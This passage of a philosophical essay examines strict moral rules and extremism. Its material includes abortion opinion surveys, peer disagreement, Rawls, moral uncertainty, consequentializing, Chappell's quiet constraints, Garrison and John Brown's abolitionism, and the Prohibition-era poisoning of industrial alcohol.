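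The volunteers' agreement with people who refuse is part of the explanation. About 70% of the volunteers in the footbridge studies would refuse to push the man, and they strongly preferred people who refused. The minority who would push him mostly showed no preference. FORRT's record of replications, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists a 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets that clearly confirmed the main finding. A later study was less favourable. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) varied five features of the dilemmas and found that the volunteers' own views mattered much more than those features, and that each side favoured people who shared its view.

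The trust may also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma…* (2018) found that people who refused the sacrifice looked more trustworthy to others but were no more trustworthy when they decided how much money to return.

All of these studies are about harming one person to save others, which Singer's essay doesn't recommend. He defends another part of consequentialism, impartiality, which means caring as much about a stranger in Bengal as about a neighbour. Impartiality seems to have a social drawback too. In three experiments with 1,378 people, *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* found that bystanders cooperated less with someone who helped impartially than with someone who favoured those close to them. The bystanders saw the impartial helper as less warm, and this explained the difference, rather than any doubt about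 the helper's competence.

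## Abortion: where the two sides disagree

In the American abortion debate, each side calls the other extremist. Supporters of abortion rights routinely describe near-total bans as extreme, and The Federalist (2026), a conservative magazine, calls the opposite policy "radical unlimited abortion-for-all". Many people also doubt both sides' motives. In YouGov's May survey *Abortion* (2026), only 33% thought that opponents of a constitutional right to abortion mainly want to protect children's lives, and only 50% thought that supporters of that right mainly want to protect women's rights.

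People who disagree about abortion may disagree about the facts, whom a moral rule protects, whether the rule has exceptions, or whether the law should enforce it. Only the question of exceptions concerns how strict the rule is, so much of what sounds like a dispute about extremism is about one of the other questions.

### Facts, persons, exceptions and laws

In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the US Constitution contains no right to abortion, and some states then banned it. YouGov found that 63% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans think the ruling has led to more deaths among pregnant women. The two sides also disagree about when fetuses can feel pain. The Federalist says they can by the start of the second trimester, at about 14 weeks, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says they can't until at least 24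 weeks.

Better evidence could settle these questions without ending the dispute. People who think an embryo has a right to life from conception don't base that view on its ability to feel pain, since an embryo of a few cells can't feel any.

Two people can both accept Anscombe's absolute ban on killing the innocent and still disagree about abortion if only one of them thinks an embryo is a person. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal in All* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports a survey of 8,512 adults in which 39% strongly identified with the statement that an embryo is a person with rights, while 43% identified with it little or not at all.

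Even if both sides agreed that a fetus is a person, they might still disagree about abortion. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asks you to imagine waking up in hospital connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argues that if you may unplug yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy even if the fetus is a person. Harman (2015) notes that someone can be persuaded of this conditional claim while still unsure whether unplugging the violinist is permissible. Critics reply that unplugging lets the violinist die of his illness, whereas most abortions kill the fetus. This dispute, like the one about the trolley and the footbridge, is about which acts the rule covers.

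AP-NORC's *Support for legal abortion remains strong* (2025) reports that large majorities of both parties would allow abortion after rape or when the pregnancy seriously endangers the woman's health. Someone who thinks embryos are persons but would allow abortion after rape is making a real exception to the rule against abortion, because an embryo conceived by rape is as innocent as any other. They are letting the woman's claim outweigh the embryo's.

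Finally, people can think an act is wrong without wanting to ban it. In May 2026, 41% of Americans told Gallup (2026) that abortion is morally wrong, but only 17% said it should be illegal in all circumstances. In Pew Research Center's *America's Abortion Quandary* (2022), 48% said abortion is sometimes morally wrong but should be legal anyway.

### Two strict positions and two in between

The Catholic Church teaches that intentionally killing an embryo or fetus is always gravely wrong, whether as a goal or as a means. The Church applies the doctrine of double effect, so doctors may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb even though they know the fetus will die. But they may not kill the fetus to save her life, even if both will otherwise die. The Church also teaches that the law must protect the unborn.

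The National Institute for Reproductive Health (2024), an advocacy group, takes a strict pro-choice position. It works for "liberation from laws that ban or restrict abortion care" and says public opinion never justifies compromising on health or safety.

Many people hold views between these two positions. Gradualists think a fetus matters more as it develops, so almost any reason can justify an early abortion, but only a grave reason can justify a late one. Other people would never have an abortion themselves, because they think it kills a person, but want the law to let each woman decide. They often call themselves "personally opposed".

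| Position | Facts that could change it | Whom it protects | Exceptions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Catholic | None about pain or survival outside the womb | Every embryo, from conception | None for intentional killing | Ban abortion |
| Strict pro-choice | None about the fetus's development | The woman, whatever the fetus's status | None to her right to decide | No restrictions |
| Gradualist | When a fetus becomes conscious or could survive | The woman, and increasingly the fetus | Many early, few late | A time limit, with exceptions |
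| Personally opposed | Whether bans save fetuses or harm women | Every embryo, from conception | None in one's own conduct | Let each woman decide |

The strict Catholic moral rule forbids killing an embryo, while the strict pro-choice rule forbids the state from making a woman stay pregnant. Someone could follow both by never having an abortion and never voting to restrict abortion. The rules conflict only because the Church also holds that the state must protect embryos. This difference between the rules may help explain why, in Hartig and colleagues' survey, a third of Americans said that both "an embryo is a person with rights" and a statement that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman described their views at least somewhat well.

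Personally opposing abortion but letting others decide is harder to defend than it looks. Hardly anyone would take that position on killing toddlers. Someone who thinks an embryo is a person therefore needs a reason to treat it differently in law, such as evidence that bans don't work. But most opponents of abortion also treat it differently from other killings in some way. In YouGov's survey, only 18% of Americans supported charging women who have abortions with murder, and 65% were opposed.

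### How many people mean "always" or "never"

Recent surveys disagree about how many Americans take an absolute position:

| Survey | Adults surveyed | Always legal | Always illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | 1,001 | 33% | 17% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,109 | 30% | 8% |
| Hartig and colleagues (Pew), January 2026 | 8,512 | 23% | 11% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | 1,437 | 25% | 9% |

The total is 50% in Gallup's survey and 34% in Pew's. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Gallup first offers only "any", "certain" or no circumstances, so people who want very few limits may choose "any". Pew also offers "legal in most cases". YouGov's second-strictest answer mentions danger to the mother's life, which may attract people who would otherwise say "never".

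Some of these people drop the absolute answer when asked about exceptions. When Pew surveyed 10,441 adults in March 2022, 25% first said abortion should be "legal in all cases", but 19% still held that view after a follow-up question about exceptions. The share saying "illegal in all cases" fell from 10% to 8%. If people changed their answers at the same rates in January 2026, about 17% of adults wanted abortion to be legal with no exceptions, and 9% wanted it to be illegal with none.

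People allow more exceptions when asked about particular cases. The 19th (2023), a news organisation, surveyed 20,191 adults with SurveyMonkey. Nine percent wanted abortion to be illegal in all circumstances, but only 61% of that group then said it should be available under no circumstances. About 21% of them would allow it to save the woman's life, and about 16% after rape or incest. Richard Roman, a veteran living in Florida, told reporters that he supported a complete ban but also wanted exceptions for rape, incest, minors and danger to the woman's health. He thought Florida's ban, though less strict than a complete one, was unfair because it lacked some of these exceptions.

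Of the 30% who said "always legal", only 83% said abortion should be legal if the fetus would not survive. It is hard to see why someone who supports abortion in every other case would oppose it in this one, so some of the other 17% were probably answering carelessly. The same may be true of some apparent exceptions on the other side, although Roman clearly meant his.

According to Good Authority's *The deep complexity of public opinion about abortion* (2026), Natalie Hernandez, a political scientist at Yale, asked a more precise question. She gave people six reasons for an abortion, from a threat to the woman's life to not wanting a child of that sex. For each reason, they chose the latest point at which it should be legal: never, 6, 12, 15, 24 or 40 weeks. Many who had said "always legal" set significant limits, and many who had said "never" allowed some abortions. People gave very similar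 answers eight weeks later, so the answers weren't random. Her paper *Simplified or Misunderstood*, based on 69,752 responses, found that Democrats and Republicans who choose the same answer to a standard question want systematically different policies.

If "extremist" means far from the majority view, it fits people who really would allow no exceptions, and they are fewer than the headline figures suggest. But the majority view differs between groups. In Pew's 2022 survey, 53% of atheists wanted abortion to be legal without exception, so that was the majority view among atheists. Only 10% of US Catholics wanted it to be illegal without exception, while 13% wanted it to be legal without exception, so the strict Catholic position on the law is a fringe view among American Catholics.

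### Disagreement between equals

Strict believers on each side know that intelligent, well-informed people disagree with them. Philosophers have asked whether this disagreement alone is a reason to be less confident.

The usual starting point is a simpler case, in which you and a friend with equally good eyesight watch a horse race from equally good seats, and you think Horse A won while your friend thinks Horse B did. Kelly (2010) describes the "equal weight view", which implies that you should both suspend judgment until you get more evidence. The argument for it is that you would otherwise be favouring your own opinion only because it is yours. If you did this over a hundred races, you could absurdly conclude that you were the better judge just because your friend had so often disagreed with you.

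The equal weight view seems to require nearly everyone to become agnostic about abortion. Adam Elga, who defends the view, argues that it doesn't. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, but also about related questions, such as whether people have souls and what rights there are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even if Beth is just as clever and well-informed, Ann has no reason to consider her equally reliable on abortion.

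This lets strict believers keep their confidence rather too easily, since members of a cult could dismiss every outsider the same way. In Seminar's *Persistent disagreement*, Catherine Elgin makes a related point about two paleontologists, Jack and Jill. If Jack can easily dismiss Jill's opinion, her disagreement gives him no reason to look for more evidence or re-examine his position, and he loses a way of finding his mistakes.

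Elga's argument also implies that disagreement should worry strict believers most when it comes from people who share nearly all their other beliefs. A strict Catholic can discount an atheist's opinion more easily than that of a devout Catholic theologian who would allow an abortion when mother and fetus would otherwise both die. Similarly, a strict pro-choice activist has more reason to listen to a fellow feminist who favours a limit at 24 weeks than to a bishop.

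Some philosophers reject the equal weight view. On the "right reasons" view, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion, even if an equal has misjudged it. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, makes a similar point about Jane, a politician who already holds the best position on a controversial issue. Other people's disagreement gives her no reason to correct it. That is true, but it doesn't help Jane find out whether her position is the best, and her opponents are likely to believe that theirs is.

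Being less confident in a rule is different from believing in a less strict rule. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that abortion is always wrong, and disagreement with her equals reduces this to 60%. The rule she is now 60% sure of still has no exceptions. The disagreement gives her a reason to doubt the rule, but not to replace it with one that permits abortion after rape.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

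The political philosopher John Rawls was more interested in what people may impose on each other than in whether they should change their beliefs. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, even if nobody is stupid or selfish. He called the reasons for this the "burdens of judgment": the evidence is complicated, people weigh the same considerations differently, moral concepts are vague, and each person's judgment depends partly on the life they have led.

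Rawls concluded that citizens should settle fundamental political questions with reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. A Catholic may believe that God forbids abortion, but that belief alone can't justify banning it for people of other faiths or none. An argument from everyone's equal right to life is more promising because it doesn't depend on revelation.

In a footnote on abortion, Rawls weighed respect for human life, the reproduction of society over time and the equality of women. He thought that any reasonable balance would give women a right to abortion in the first three months. Critics objected that he had assumed his conclusion. He later said that he had only expressed an opinion, and that Catholics could argue against abortion in terms other citizens could accept. If they lost the vote, he thought, they should accept the law as legitimate, though they need not have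 abortions themselves.

If Rawls is right, a strict Catholic has a reason to accept legal abortion while keeping the moral rule against it. This is the best defence of opposing abortion personally but not in law. The argument is also a problem for the strict pro-choice position, because a person who rejects every legal restriction, even in the ninth month, is also imposing a contested view about who counts morally.

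Rawls requires us to justify laws to one another as free and equal citizens, but a strict Catholic has a strong reply, which is that the dispute is about whether a fetus is already among those whom the law must protect. If many thoughtful people came to believe that newborns are not persons, most parents would still want the law to protect newborns. Reasonable disagreement is a good reason not to impose a religion on people, but a much weaker reason to allow what one believes to be killing. Rawls therefore gives a strict believer a reason to look for arguments that outsiders can accept and to obey a law that goes the other way, but probably not a reason to stop trying to change that law.

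### When one per cent outweighs everything

Someone who isn't sure which moral view is true still has to act. This moral uncertainty differs from a judge's doubt about a defendant's guilt, which is uncertainty about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli discusses Agnes, who is considering an abortion and thinks it is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong.

One proposal is that Agnes should maximize expected value, weighting each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose she is 99% sure that ending the pregnancy would be better than continuing it by 100 units of value. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which abortion is infinitely wrong. If we count continuing the pregnancy as zero, the expected value of ending it is:

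0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

So Agnes must continue the pregnancy, and the theory she is 99% sure of makes no difference. The answer would be the same if ending the pregnancy were better by a billion units, or if she gave the strict theory only one chance in a billion. A large finite number can have the same effect. If the strict theory made abortion worse by 10,000 units, its 1% chance would count for 100 units against the other theory's 99.

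This result favours whichever side claims that more is at stake. But a legislator might give a 1% probability to the view that permitting abortion is infinitely wrong and 1% to the view that forcing a woman to stay pregnant is infinitely wrong. Both ways of voting then have an expected value of minus infinity, so the method doesn't recommend either.

Philosophers have several ways of blocking this:

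- **Ignore moral uncertainty.** Brian Weatherson thinks a cook is wrong to add a powder that might be arsenic, but that Agnes does nothing wrong unless abortion really is wrong. If she avoided it only because it might be wrong, she would be caring about morality in the abstract instead of about people.
- **Deny that the theories share a scale.** A unit of wrongness on one theory may have no equivalent on another, in which case we can't add them up. Agnes could instead follow the theory she thinks most likely.
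- **Give each theory a limited say.** If the best choice on each theory scores 1 and the worst scores 0, ending the pregnancy gets 0.99 and continuing it gets 0.01.
- **Reject the infinity.** Absolutists say that one must never do certain things. They needn't add that doing them is infinitely bad, or that any chance of doing them is forbidden. They can use a risk threshold, as they do for uncertain facts, and 1% may be below it.

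All of these have drawbacks. Sepielli replies to Weatherson that someone who gives a 50% chance to the view that animal suffering matters can be moved by the animals themselves, though less strongly than someone who is certain. Agnes could be moved by concern for the fetus in the same way. Following the most likely theory means ignoring the others even when that theory has only a 34% chance of being true. Giving every theory the same limited influence ignores that far more may be at stake on one theory than on another. Ignoring tiny probabilities helps with some of Wilkinson's gambles, but it does not help here because 1% is not tiny.

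Rejecting the infinity seems best, since an act can always be wrong without being infinitely bad. But Agnes still has to weigh the risk by deciding how likely it is that abortion is wrong, how wrong it would be, and what continuing the pregnancy would mean for her. Sepielli points out that even the assumption that continuing a pregnancy is morally safe can be disputed.

Moral uncertainty is an odd reason for a strict Catholic to soften, because it often supports strictness. Napier, a philosopher at Villanova University, argues that people shouldn't act on beliefs that are open to a certain kind of doubt when doing so would mean killing human beings. Pope John Paul II reasoned similarly in 1995, writing that the mere probability that an embryo is a person would justify a clear ban on killing it. But the Church does not accept this reasoning for every possible sin. Catholic theologians once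 argued over "rigorism", which forbids any act that might be a sin, and "laxism", which allows any act that might not be. Popes condemned both in the late seventeenth century.

Doubt about whether a fetus is a person is a bigger problem for the strict pro-choice position than for the strict pro-life one, at least as a view about what a woman should do. A woman who is 80% sure that a late fetus isn't a person has some reason to hesitate before having an abortion. But this need not change her opinion about the law, since she may also be unsure whether the state can ever be right to force someone to continue a pregnancy.

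### Can every rule become a ranking of outcomes?

Some philosophers think the difference between following rules and promoting good outcomes is smaller than it looks. They "consequentialize" a moral theory by turning it into a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. If a theory forbids an act, the ranking places the outcome in which you do it below the outcomes of the permitted alternatives.

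One strict rule forbids killing one innocent person to stop other people from killing five. An ordinary consequentialist prefers one killing to five. To reproduce the rule, we have to count the act itself as part of the outcome and let the ranking of outcomes depend on whose act it is. Each person then ranks "I kill one" below "others kill five". If the rule also forbids me to kill one person today to stop myself from killing two tomorrow, my ranking has to depend on the time as well.

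Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defends a view he calls "Kantsequentialism". He distinguishes two ways a theory can contain a constraint. It can forbid a type of act absolutely, or it can give people the goal of not doing such acts and let them weigh that goal against their others. By this test, threshold deontologists belong with consequentialists, because they weigh constraints against other goals.

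Portmore also shows that an absolute prohibition can be flexible if it forbids only a very specific act, such as taking a risk *p* of murdering someone in order to save fewer than *p* × 1,000 lives. In his example, Paola can spin a wheel that will certainly save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. She may not spin it, because a 50% risk requires saving at least 500. This prohibition has no exceptions only because they are already written into the rule, and it permits the same acts as a threshold of a thousand lives. It isn't absolutism as defined at the start, because enough good would make the killing permissible.

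Even so, consequentializing doesn't show that the frameworks are the same. In traditional consequentialism, everyone shares the goal of making the world better, but that shared goal is lost once the ranking of outcomes differs from person to person. The order of explanation also differs. A consequentialist thinks killing is wrong because its outcome is bad, while someone who consequentializes a rule against killing ranks the outcome low because killing is wrong.

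The translation also doesn't make a strict rule less strict. If no number of lives can justify an abortion, then the outcome in which I have one ranks below every outcome in which I don't, however many people die. Portmore notes that Kant's idea of dignity allows no trade-offs, not even for the sake of more dignity, so a theory that captures it has to forbid some acts absolutely. People who found that extreme before the translation should find it just as extreme afterwards. But the translation does show that a strict believer can have orderly preferences, so strictness alone isn't evidence of confusion.

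### Whether others should follow the rule

If each person has their own ranking, it isn't clear what a bystander should hope for when someone else is tempted to kill one person to save five. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, distinguishes two answers. "Quiet" deontologists think a constraint gives only the agent a reason to refuse, so a bystander should hope the agent breaks it and saves more people. "Robust" deontologists think bystanders should also want the agent to respect it.

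Chappell argues that the robust view is inconsistent. His argument compares four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | The agent refuses to kill, and murderers kill five | 5 |
| Successful Prevention | The agent kills one, which saves the five | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | The agent kills one, but murderers kill the five anyway | 6 |
| Six Killings | Murderers kill six | 6 |

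On the robust view, a bystander may prefer Five Killings to Successful Prevention. But once the agent has killed the one, everyone should care a great deal about whether the five survive, so Successful Prevention is better than Failed Prevention by much more than one murder. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, because the same number die and someone was at least trying to save lives. Together, these claims imply that Five Killings is better than Six Killings by much more than one murder, even though they differ by exactly one murder.

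Chappell concludes that moral constraints either don't exist or are quiet. If they are quiet, people who follow a rule have no reason to want anyone else to follow it when breaking it would do more good. They should even be glad if others become consequentialists.

The obvious reply is that respect for persons extends to what others do. If a constraint exists because the victim has dignity, and not because the agent wants to avoid guilt, a bystander who cheers on the killer also fails to respect the victim. Chappell agrees that this makes the robust view attractive but thinks his argument still refutes that view.

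A defender of the robust view could say that opposing an act is different from ranking outcomes. A bystander can object to the killing while it is still a choice and then, once the victim is dead, hope that the five survive. Decent people would probably react this way, but the reply gives up part of the robust view, because the bystander no longer claims to prefer the outcome in which the five die. Defenders of quiet constraints also have a practical reason to want others to follow the rule. People who think they are killing for the greater good are often mistaken, so the world may go better if most people refuse. Chappell accepts that this reason is coherent but doubts that it extends to many questions of public policy.

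The quiet view has different implications from being personally opposed to abortion, although it sounds like a philosophical version of that position. A strict Catholic who takes the quiet view still believes that an abortion kills a person and that a death is bad whoever causes it. These beliefs are an ordinary reason to want fewer abortions, and to support a ban if it would prevent more deaths than it caused.

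Chappell's argument matters more in the rare cases where following the rule leads to more deaths than breaking it. Suppose a pregnant woman and her fetus will both die unless a doctor ends the pregnancy. On the quiet view, a Catholic doctor must refuse, but a Catholic bystander should hope that another doctor will perform the abortion. A Catholic legislator would then have no reason to ban abortion in such a case and a good reason to write an exception into the law, while still believing that the moral rule has no exceptions.

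## Abolition and Prohibition: reformers called fanatics

Opponents of abortion often compare themselves to the campaigners who wanted to end American slavery. Many Americans thought those campaigners were fanatics, but hardly anyone thinks so now. By contrast, the campaigners who banned alcohol in 1920 had the backing of legislatures in 46 of the 48 states, but they have few defenders today.

The two movements overlapped. William Lloyd Garrison, the best-known abolitionist, edited a temperance newspaper before he campaigned against slavery, and John Brown, the most violent abolitionist, smashed barrels of whiskey. Abolitionists and prohibitionists both refused to compromise with what they considered evil, but they differed in what they would do to people to get rid of it.

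### Immediate or gradual emancipation

On 1 January 1831, Garrison, a 25-year-old printer, published the first issue of *The Liberator* in Boston. He demanded immediate freedom for the roughly two million people enslaved in the United States and apologised for having once supported gradual abolition. He also opposed compensating slaveholders.

Garrison used "immediate" to describe what slaveholders ought to do, not what he expected to happen. Later that year he wrote that however hard he pressed for immediate abolition, it would be gradual in the end. But if nobody may own another person, a slaveholder who plans to stop in twenty years will be doing wrong until then.

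Gradualists also wanted slavery to end, and they could cite the northern states as a precedent. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed children born into slavery after it passed when they turned 28, but it freed nobody who was already enslaved. Gradualists feared that freeing everyone at once would leave people without land or schooling destitute and ruin owners who had bought slaves legally. They also thought Garrison's demands would harden southern resistance and might break up the Union. Abraham Lincoln, then a young state legislator, wrote in 1837 that slavery was unjust but that abolitionist agitation tended to make its evils worse.

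Much of the dispute over gradual abolition was about facts, and the evidence went partly against the gradualists. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies in 1834, most of them forced former slaves to work through a transition period. Antigua skipped the transition and avoided the predicted disorder. In 1862 Lincoln offered to pay the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they freed people gradually, and they refused. The gradualists were right about the danger to the Union, though, since emancipation came through a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

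Supporters of gradual abolition also tended to leave out how long some people would remain enslaved. If the whole country had copied Pennsylvania's law in 1831, someone born the day before it took effect could still have been enslaved in the 1890s.

Defenders of slavery called Garrison's followers fanatics, and the radical abolitionists took up the word with pride. The political scientist Joel Olson thinks the word fits. He regards zealotry as a strategy in which activists draw a sharp line between friends and enemies and press everyone in between to choose a side. Cassam (2021), in *Fanaticism*, replies that Olson is describing radicalism. On Cassam's account, fanatics pursue perverted ideals with unwarranted contempt for other people's interests. They treat every compromise as a betrayal and cannot doubt themselves.

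Garrison doesn't fit that description well. Cassam draws on the historian Aileen Kraditor, who found that Garrison admitted he was unsure about particular questions and invited arguments that might change his mind. He wanted antislavery societies to accept members of every religious and political view, and he believed that even slaveholders had consciences he could reach. His followers would work with people who disagreed with them if doing so didn't mean giving up a principle.

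Cassam goes too far in saying that it is hard to imagine a less fanatical campaigner than Garrison. Garrison publicly burned a copy of the US Constitution in 1854 because it protected slavery, and he wanted the free states to leave the Union. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, objected that this would abandon the enslaved to their masters. His objection was serious, because Garrison's plan would have ended the North's complicity in slavery but left people in the South worse off.

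### Garrison, Brown and Adams

In his early campaigns Garrison held a second strict rule, which he called nonresistance. It forbade the use of force, and because all governments rely on force, he rejected them all. The rule also excluded the most obvious way to free enslaved people, which was by force. He relied on persuasion instead, and his followers suffered much of the resulting harm. In 1842 Stephen Foster, another radical abolitionist, stood up uninvited at a meeting to lecture against slavery, and people threw him down a flight of stairs. He kept lecturing at other venues, where people attacked him again.

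John Brown shared Garrison's view of slavery but not his view of force. *Moral Extremism* (Case, 2020) describes the killings Brown led in May 1856, during the fighting over whether Kansas would become a slave state. Brown and a few followers took five supporters of slavery from their homes at night near Pottawatomie Creek and killed them, hacking some with broadswords. Three of the dead belonged to the Doyle family, who were poor and owned no slaves. The killers spared the youngest Doyle son, who was 16. One of Brown's own sons said the purpose was to create a "restraining fear", but the killings provoked more violence.

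In 1859 Brown seized the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to start a slave rebellion. Douglass had warned him that troops would surround him, which they soon did. The first person his men killed was Heyward Shepherd, a free black man. Case thinks a successful rebellion would probably have cost tens of thousands of lives, and that a failed one could have led to terrible reprisals. After Nat Turner's much smaller revolt in 1831, white mobs killed more than 200 black people, many of whom had nothing to do with it.

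On the day Virginia hanged Brown, Garrison called himself an "ultra" peace man and wished success to every slave insurrection. He would not use force himself, but he could consistently hope that people who didn't share his rule would win. This is close to what Chappell calls quiet deontology. Garrison later supported the Union in the Civil War.

John Quincy Adams, a former president serving in Congress, was more cautious than either man. He led the fight against the "gag rule", which kept the House of Representatives from discussing petitions against slavery until the House repealed it in 1844. In 1841 he persuaded the Supreme Court that the Africans who had rebelled on the slave ship *Amistad* were legally free, and 35 survivors returned to Sierra Leone. But Adams could not accept the abolitionists' claim that every slaveholder was a "Man-Stealer", because he had known and respected too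 many of them.

Case argues that this made Adams inconsistent. Adams believed that slavery was evil and seemed committed to the view that anyone who practised it was an evil person, but he couldn't see the slaveholders he knew as evil. The easiest solution is to deny that everyone who does something evil is an evil person. Adams could then have accepted Garrison's strict rule that owning people was always wrong and still believed that some owners had good qualities.

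### Poison in the alcohol

The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Factories still needed alcohol for paints, fuels and medicines, and since 1906 manufacturers had been able to avoid the tax on drinkable alcohol by "denaturing" theirs, or adding chemicals that make it unfit to drink. By the mid-1920s criminals were stealing about 60 million gallons of it a year, by the Treasury's estimate, and paying chemists to remove the chemicals.

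In 1926 President Calvin Coolidge's government decided to make the additives deadlier, as Deborah Blum recounts in Slate. The new formulas included kerosene, benzene, mercury salts and a relative of strychnine. The deadliest additive was methyl alcohol (wood alcohol), which could now make up as much as 10% of the product. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019), wood alcohol tastes like ordinary alcohol, and three drinks of it can blind a person.

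On Christmas Eve 1926, a man ran into Bellevue Hospital in New York, convinced that Santa Claus was chasing him with a baseball bat, and soon died. By the end of Christmas Day, the hospital had counted more than 60 people desperately ill and eight dead. Another 23 died in the city over the next two days. *Poison Alcohol*, a cable in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, reports that General Lincoln Andrews, who ran federal Prohibition enforcement, said it was safe to assume that officially poisoned alcohol had caused most of the holiday deaths.

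Nobody knows how many people the policy killed. Blum gives 400 deaths in New York City in 1926 and 700 in 1927. The Waimate Daily Advertiser's *U.S. Dry Laws* (1926) gives 486 for Manhattan in 1926 and 808 for New York State. The usual national figure is 10,000 deaths by the time Prohibition ended in 1933. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) traces that figure to Blum, who gave no source. The Saturday Evening Post traces it to a book by Edward Behr but could not find out how anyone had arrived at it.

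Deaths caused by the additives are also hard to separate from other deaths among drinkers. Papers Past's *Prohibition in America* reports that earlier in the decade the Census Bureau said poison liquor was killing remarkably few people and most of the dead had simply drunk too much alcohol. But the Bureau said this before the government changed the formulas, and New York's figures alone make a national total in the thousands likely.

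On 30 December 1926 Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary, announced that the government would replace the poison with something nauseating but harmless, as Papers Past's *Poison Liquor* (1927) reported. Yet in 1927 the Treasury ordered more wood alcohol at the urging of the Anti-Saloon League, the lobbying group that had led the campaign for Prohibition. It later gave up the deadly additives for about two years. Around 1930 it brought wood alcohol back because bootleggers had learned to "cook out" the milder additives, according to TIME.

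### Wheeler's defence

Wayne Wheeler, the League's lawyer and effectively its leader, said the government had no obligation to supply drinkable alcohol when the Constitution prohibited it. He called anyone who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide". In the same statement, he said that rooting out such a bad habit "costs many lives and long years of effort" (Ravenna, 2025, *Americans knew their booze was poisoned*).

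His opponents thought the punishment was absurdly out of proportion. Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey called it "legalized murder". The industrialist Pierre du Pont asked in TIME how many juries would send a man to the gallows for one drink of whiskey. Charles Norris, New York's chief medical examiner, said that the rich could afford safe liquor and that most of the victims were poor. The Chicago Tribune blamed "the curious fanaticism of Prohibition".

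Wheeler made his general case in April 1927, when he debated the lawyer Clarence Darrow before a hostile crowd at Carnegie Hall. In *Dry-Law Debate* (Darrow and Wheeler, 1927), he argues that the public welfare should come before individual desires and that the risk of becoming a drunkard far outweighs the pleasure of moderate drinking. He claims that Prohibition had reduced deaths by 200,000 a year. This is plainly an argument from consequences, though he gives no reason for crediting Prohibition with the whole fall in the death rate.

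If his figure were right, Prohibition would have saved about 140 people for each person the poison killed, since ten thousand deaths over seven years is about 1,400 a year. One member of the League made a similar comparison, calling the poison deaths insignificant next to those legal liquor had caused.

That comparison is wrong even for a consequentialist, because the government could have had Prohibition without the poison. The question is whether the poison itself prevented more than 1,400 deaths a year by scaring people away from drinking. Norris said the government knew the poison wasn't stopping anyone. The League had also lobbied to remove the "poison" warning from the containers, which makes no sense if the purpose was to frighten people.

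A strict ban on intentional killing might not have stopped the poisoning either. Snopes found no evidence that the government set out to kill drinkers, and Blum thinks officials accepted the deaths as collateral damage, so they may have foreseen the deaths without intending them. Anscombe could still have called it murder, since the officials resemble the arsonist who doesn't care whether anyone is in the house. The assistant Treasury secretary in charge of Prohibition seemed almost pleased. He said drinkers on the fringes of society were "dying off fast", and that if the result was a sober America, "a good job will have been done".

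### A limit and an aim

Garrison's rules were constraints that forbade owning a person or using force against one. Someone can obey rules like these in any situation by leaving people alone. Wheeler instead had an aim, a country without drink, and an aim doesn't by itself limit the means used to achieve it.

Suppose the government has three ways of dealing with stolen industrial alcohol. The figures are invented, apart from the 1,400 deaths.

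| Policy | Illegal liquor drunk each year | People poisoned each year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing | 100 million gallons | 0 |
| Nauseating additive | 90 million gallons | 0 |
| Poison | 89 million gallons | 1,400 |

Someone who gives reducing drinking lexical priority over everything else must choose the poison, even if it killed a million people. Someone with a constraint against poisoning people rules out the poison and picks the nauseating additive, the better of the other two options. On a graded framework, the choice depends on whether a million gallons of liquor do more harm than 1,400 deaths.

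An absolute constraint removes one option and leaves a person free to weigh the rest, while an absolute aim decides every choice except between options that serve it equally well. Objecting to the poison because it put an idea ahead of human lives is objecting to an absolute aim. That objection doesn't apply to Garrison's ban on force, which is a constraint, though it may apply to his wish to leave the Union.

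Wheeler probably didn't give sobriety absolute priority over everything else. He told the Carnegie Hall audience that his side would fight by "every honorable method", and he invited opponents to repeal the amendment legally if they could. He also never proposed shooting drinkers. But he thought his cause would save 200,000 lives a year, and he had no firm rule about what the government might do to people for its sake. Under those conditions, a person who weighs all the considerations can approve of almost any measure.

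Brown also had an aim, and a much better one. His beliefs about slavery were as strict as Garrison's, but in Kansas he didn't share Garrison's rule against force, and the Doyles died because he didn't.

### Case's vice of extremism

Case accounts for Wheeler and Brown by treating extremism as a vice. He defines extremists as people so emotionally invested in a moral conviction that they are unable or unwilling to consider competing moral considerations, or evidence that might lead them to qualify the conviction. He calls this "moral tunnel vision".

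A fanatic's conviction can be true. Case borrows a comparison from Thomas Aquinas, who said that the faster a blind horse runs, the harder it falls. The horse's speed stands for strong conviction, which is good in a person who also reflects.

One objection is that extremism is redundant as a vice, because extremists' real faults are impulsiveness, thoughtlessness or callousness. Case replies that nobody calls wrath redundant for this reason. Someone who can't control their impulses when angry is wrathful, and similarly, someone who can't reflect on their moral convictions is an extremist.

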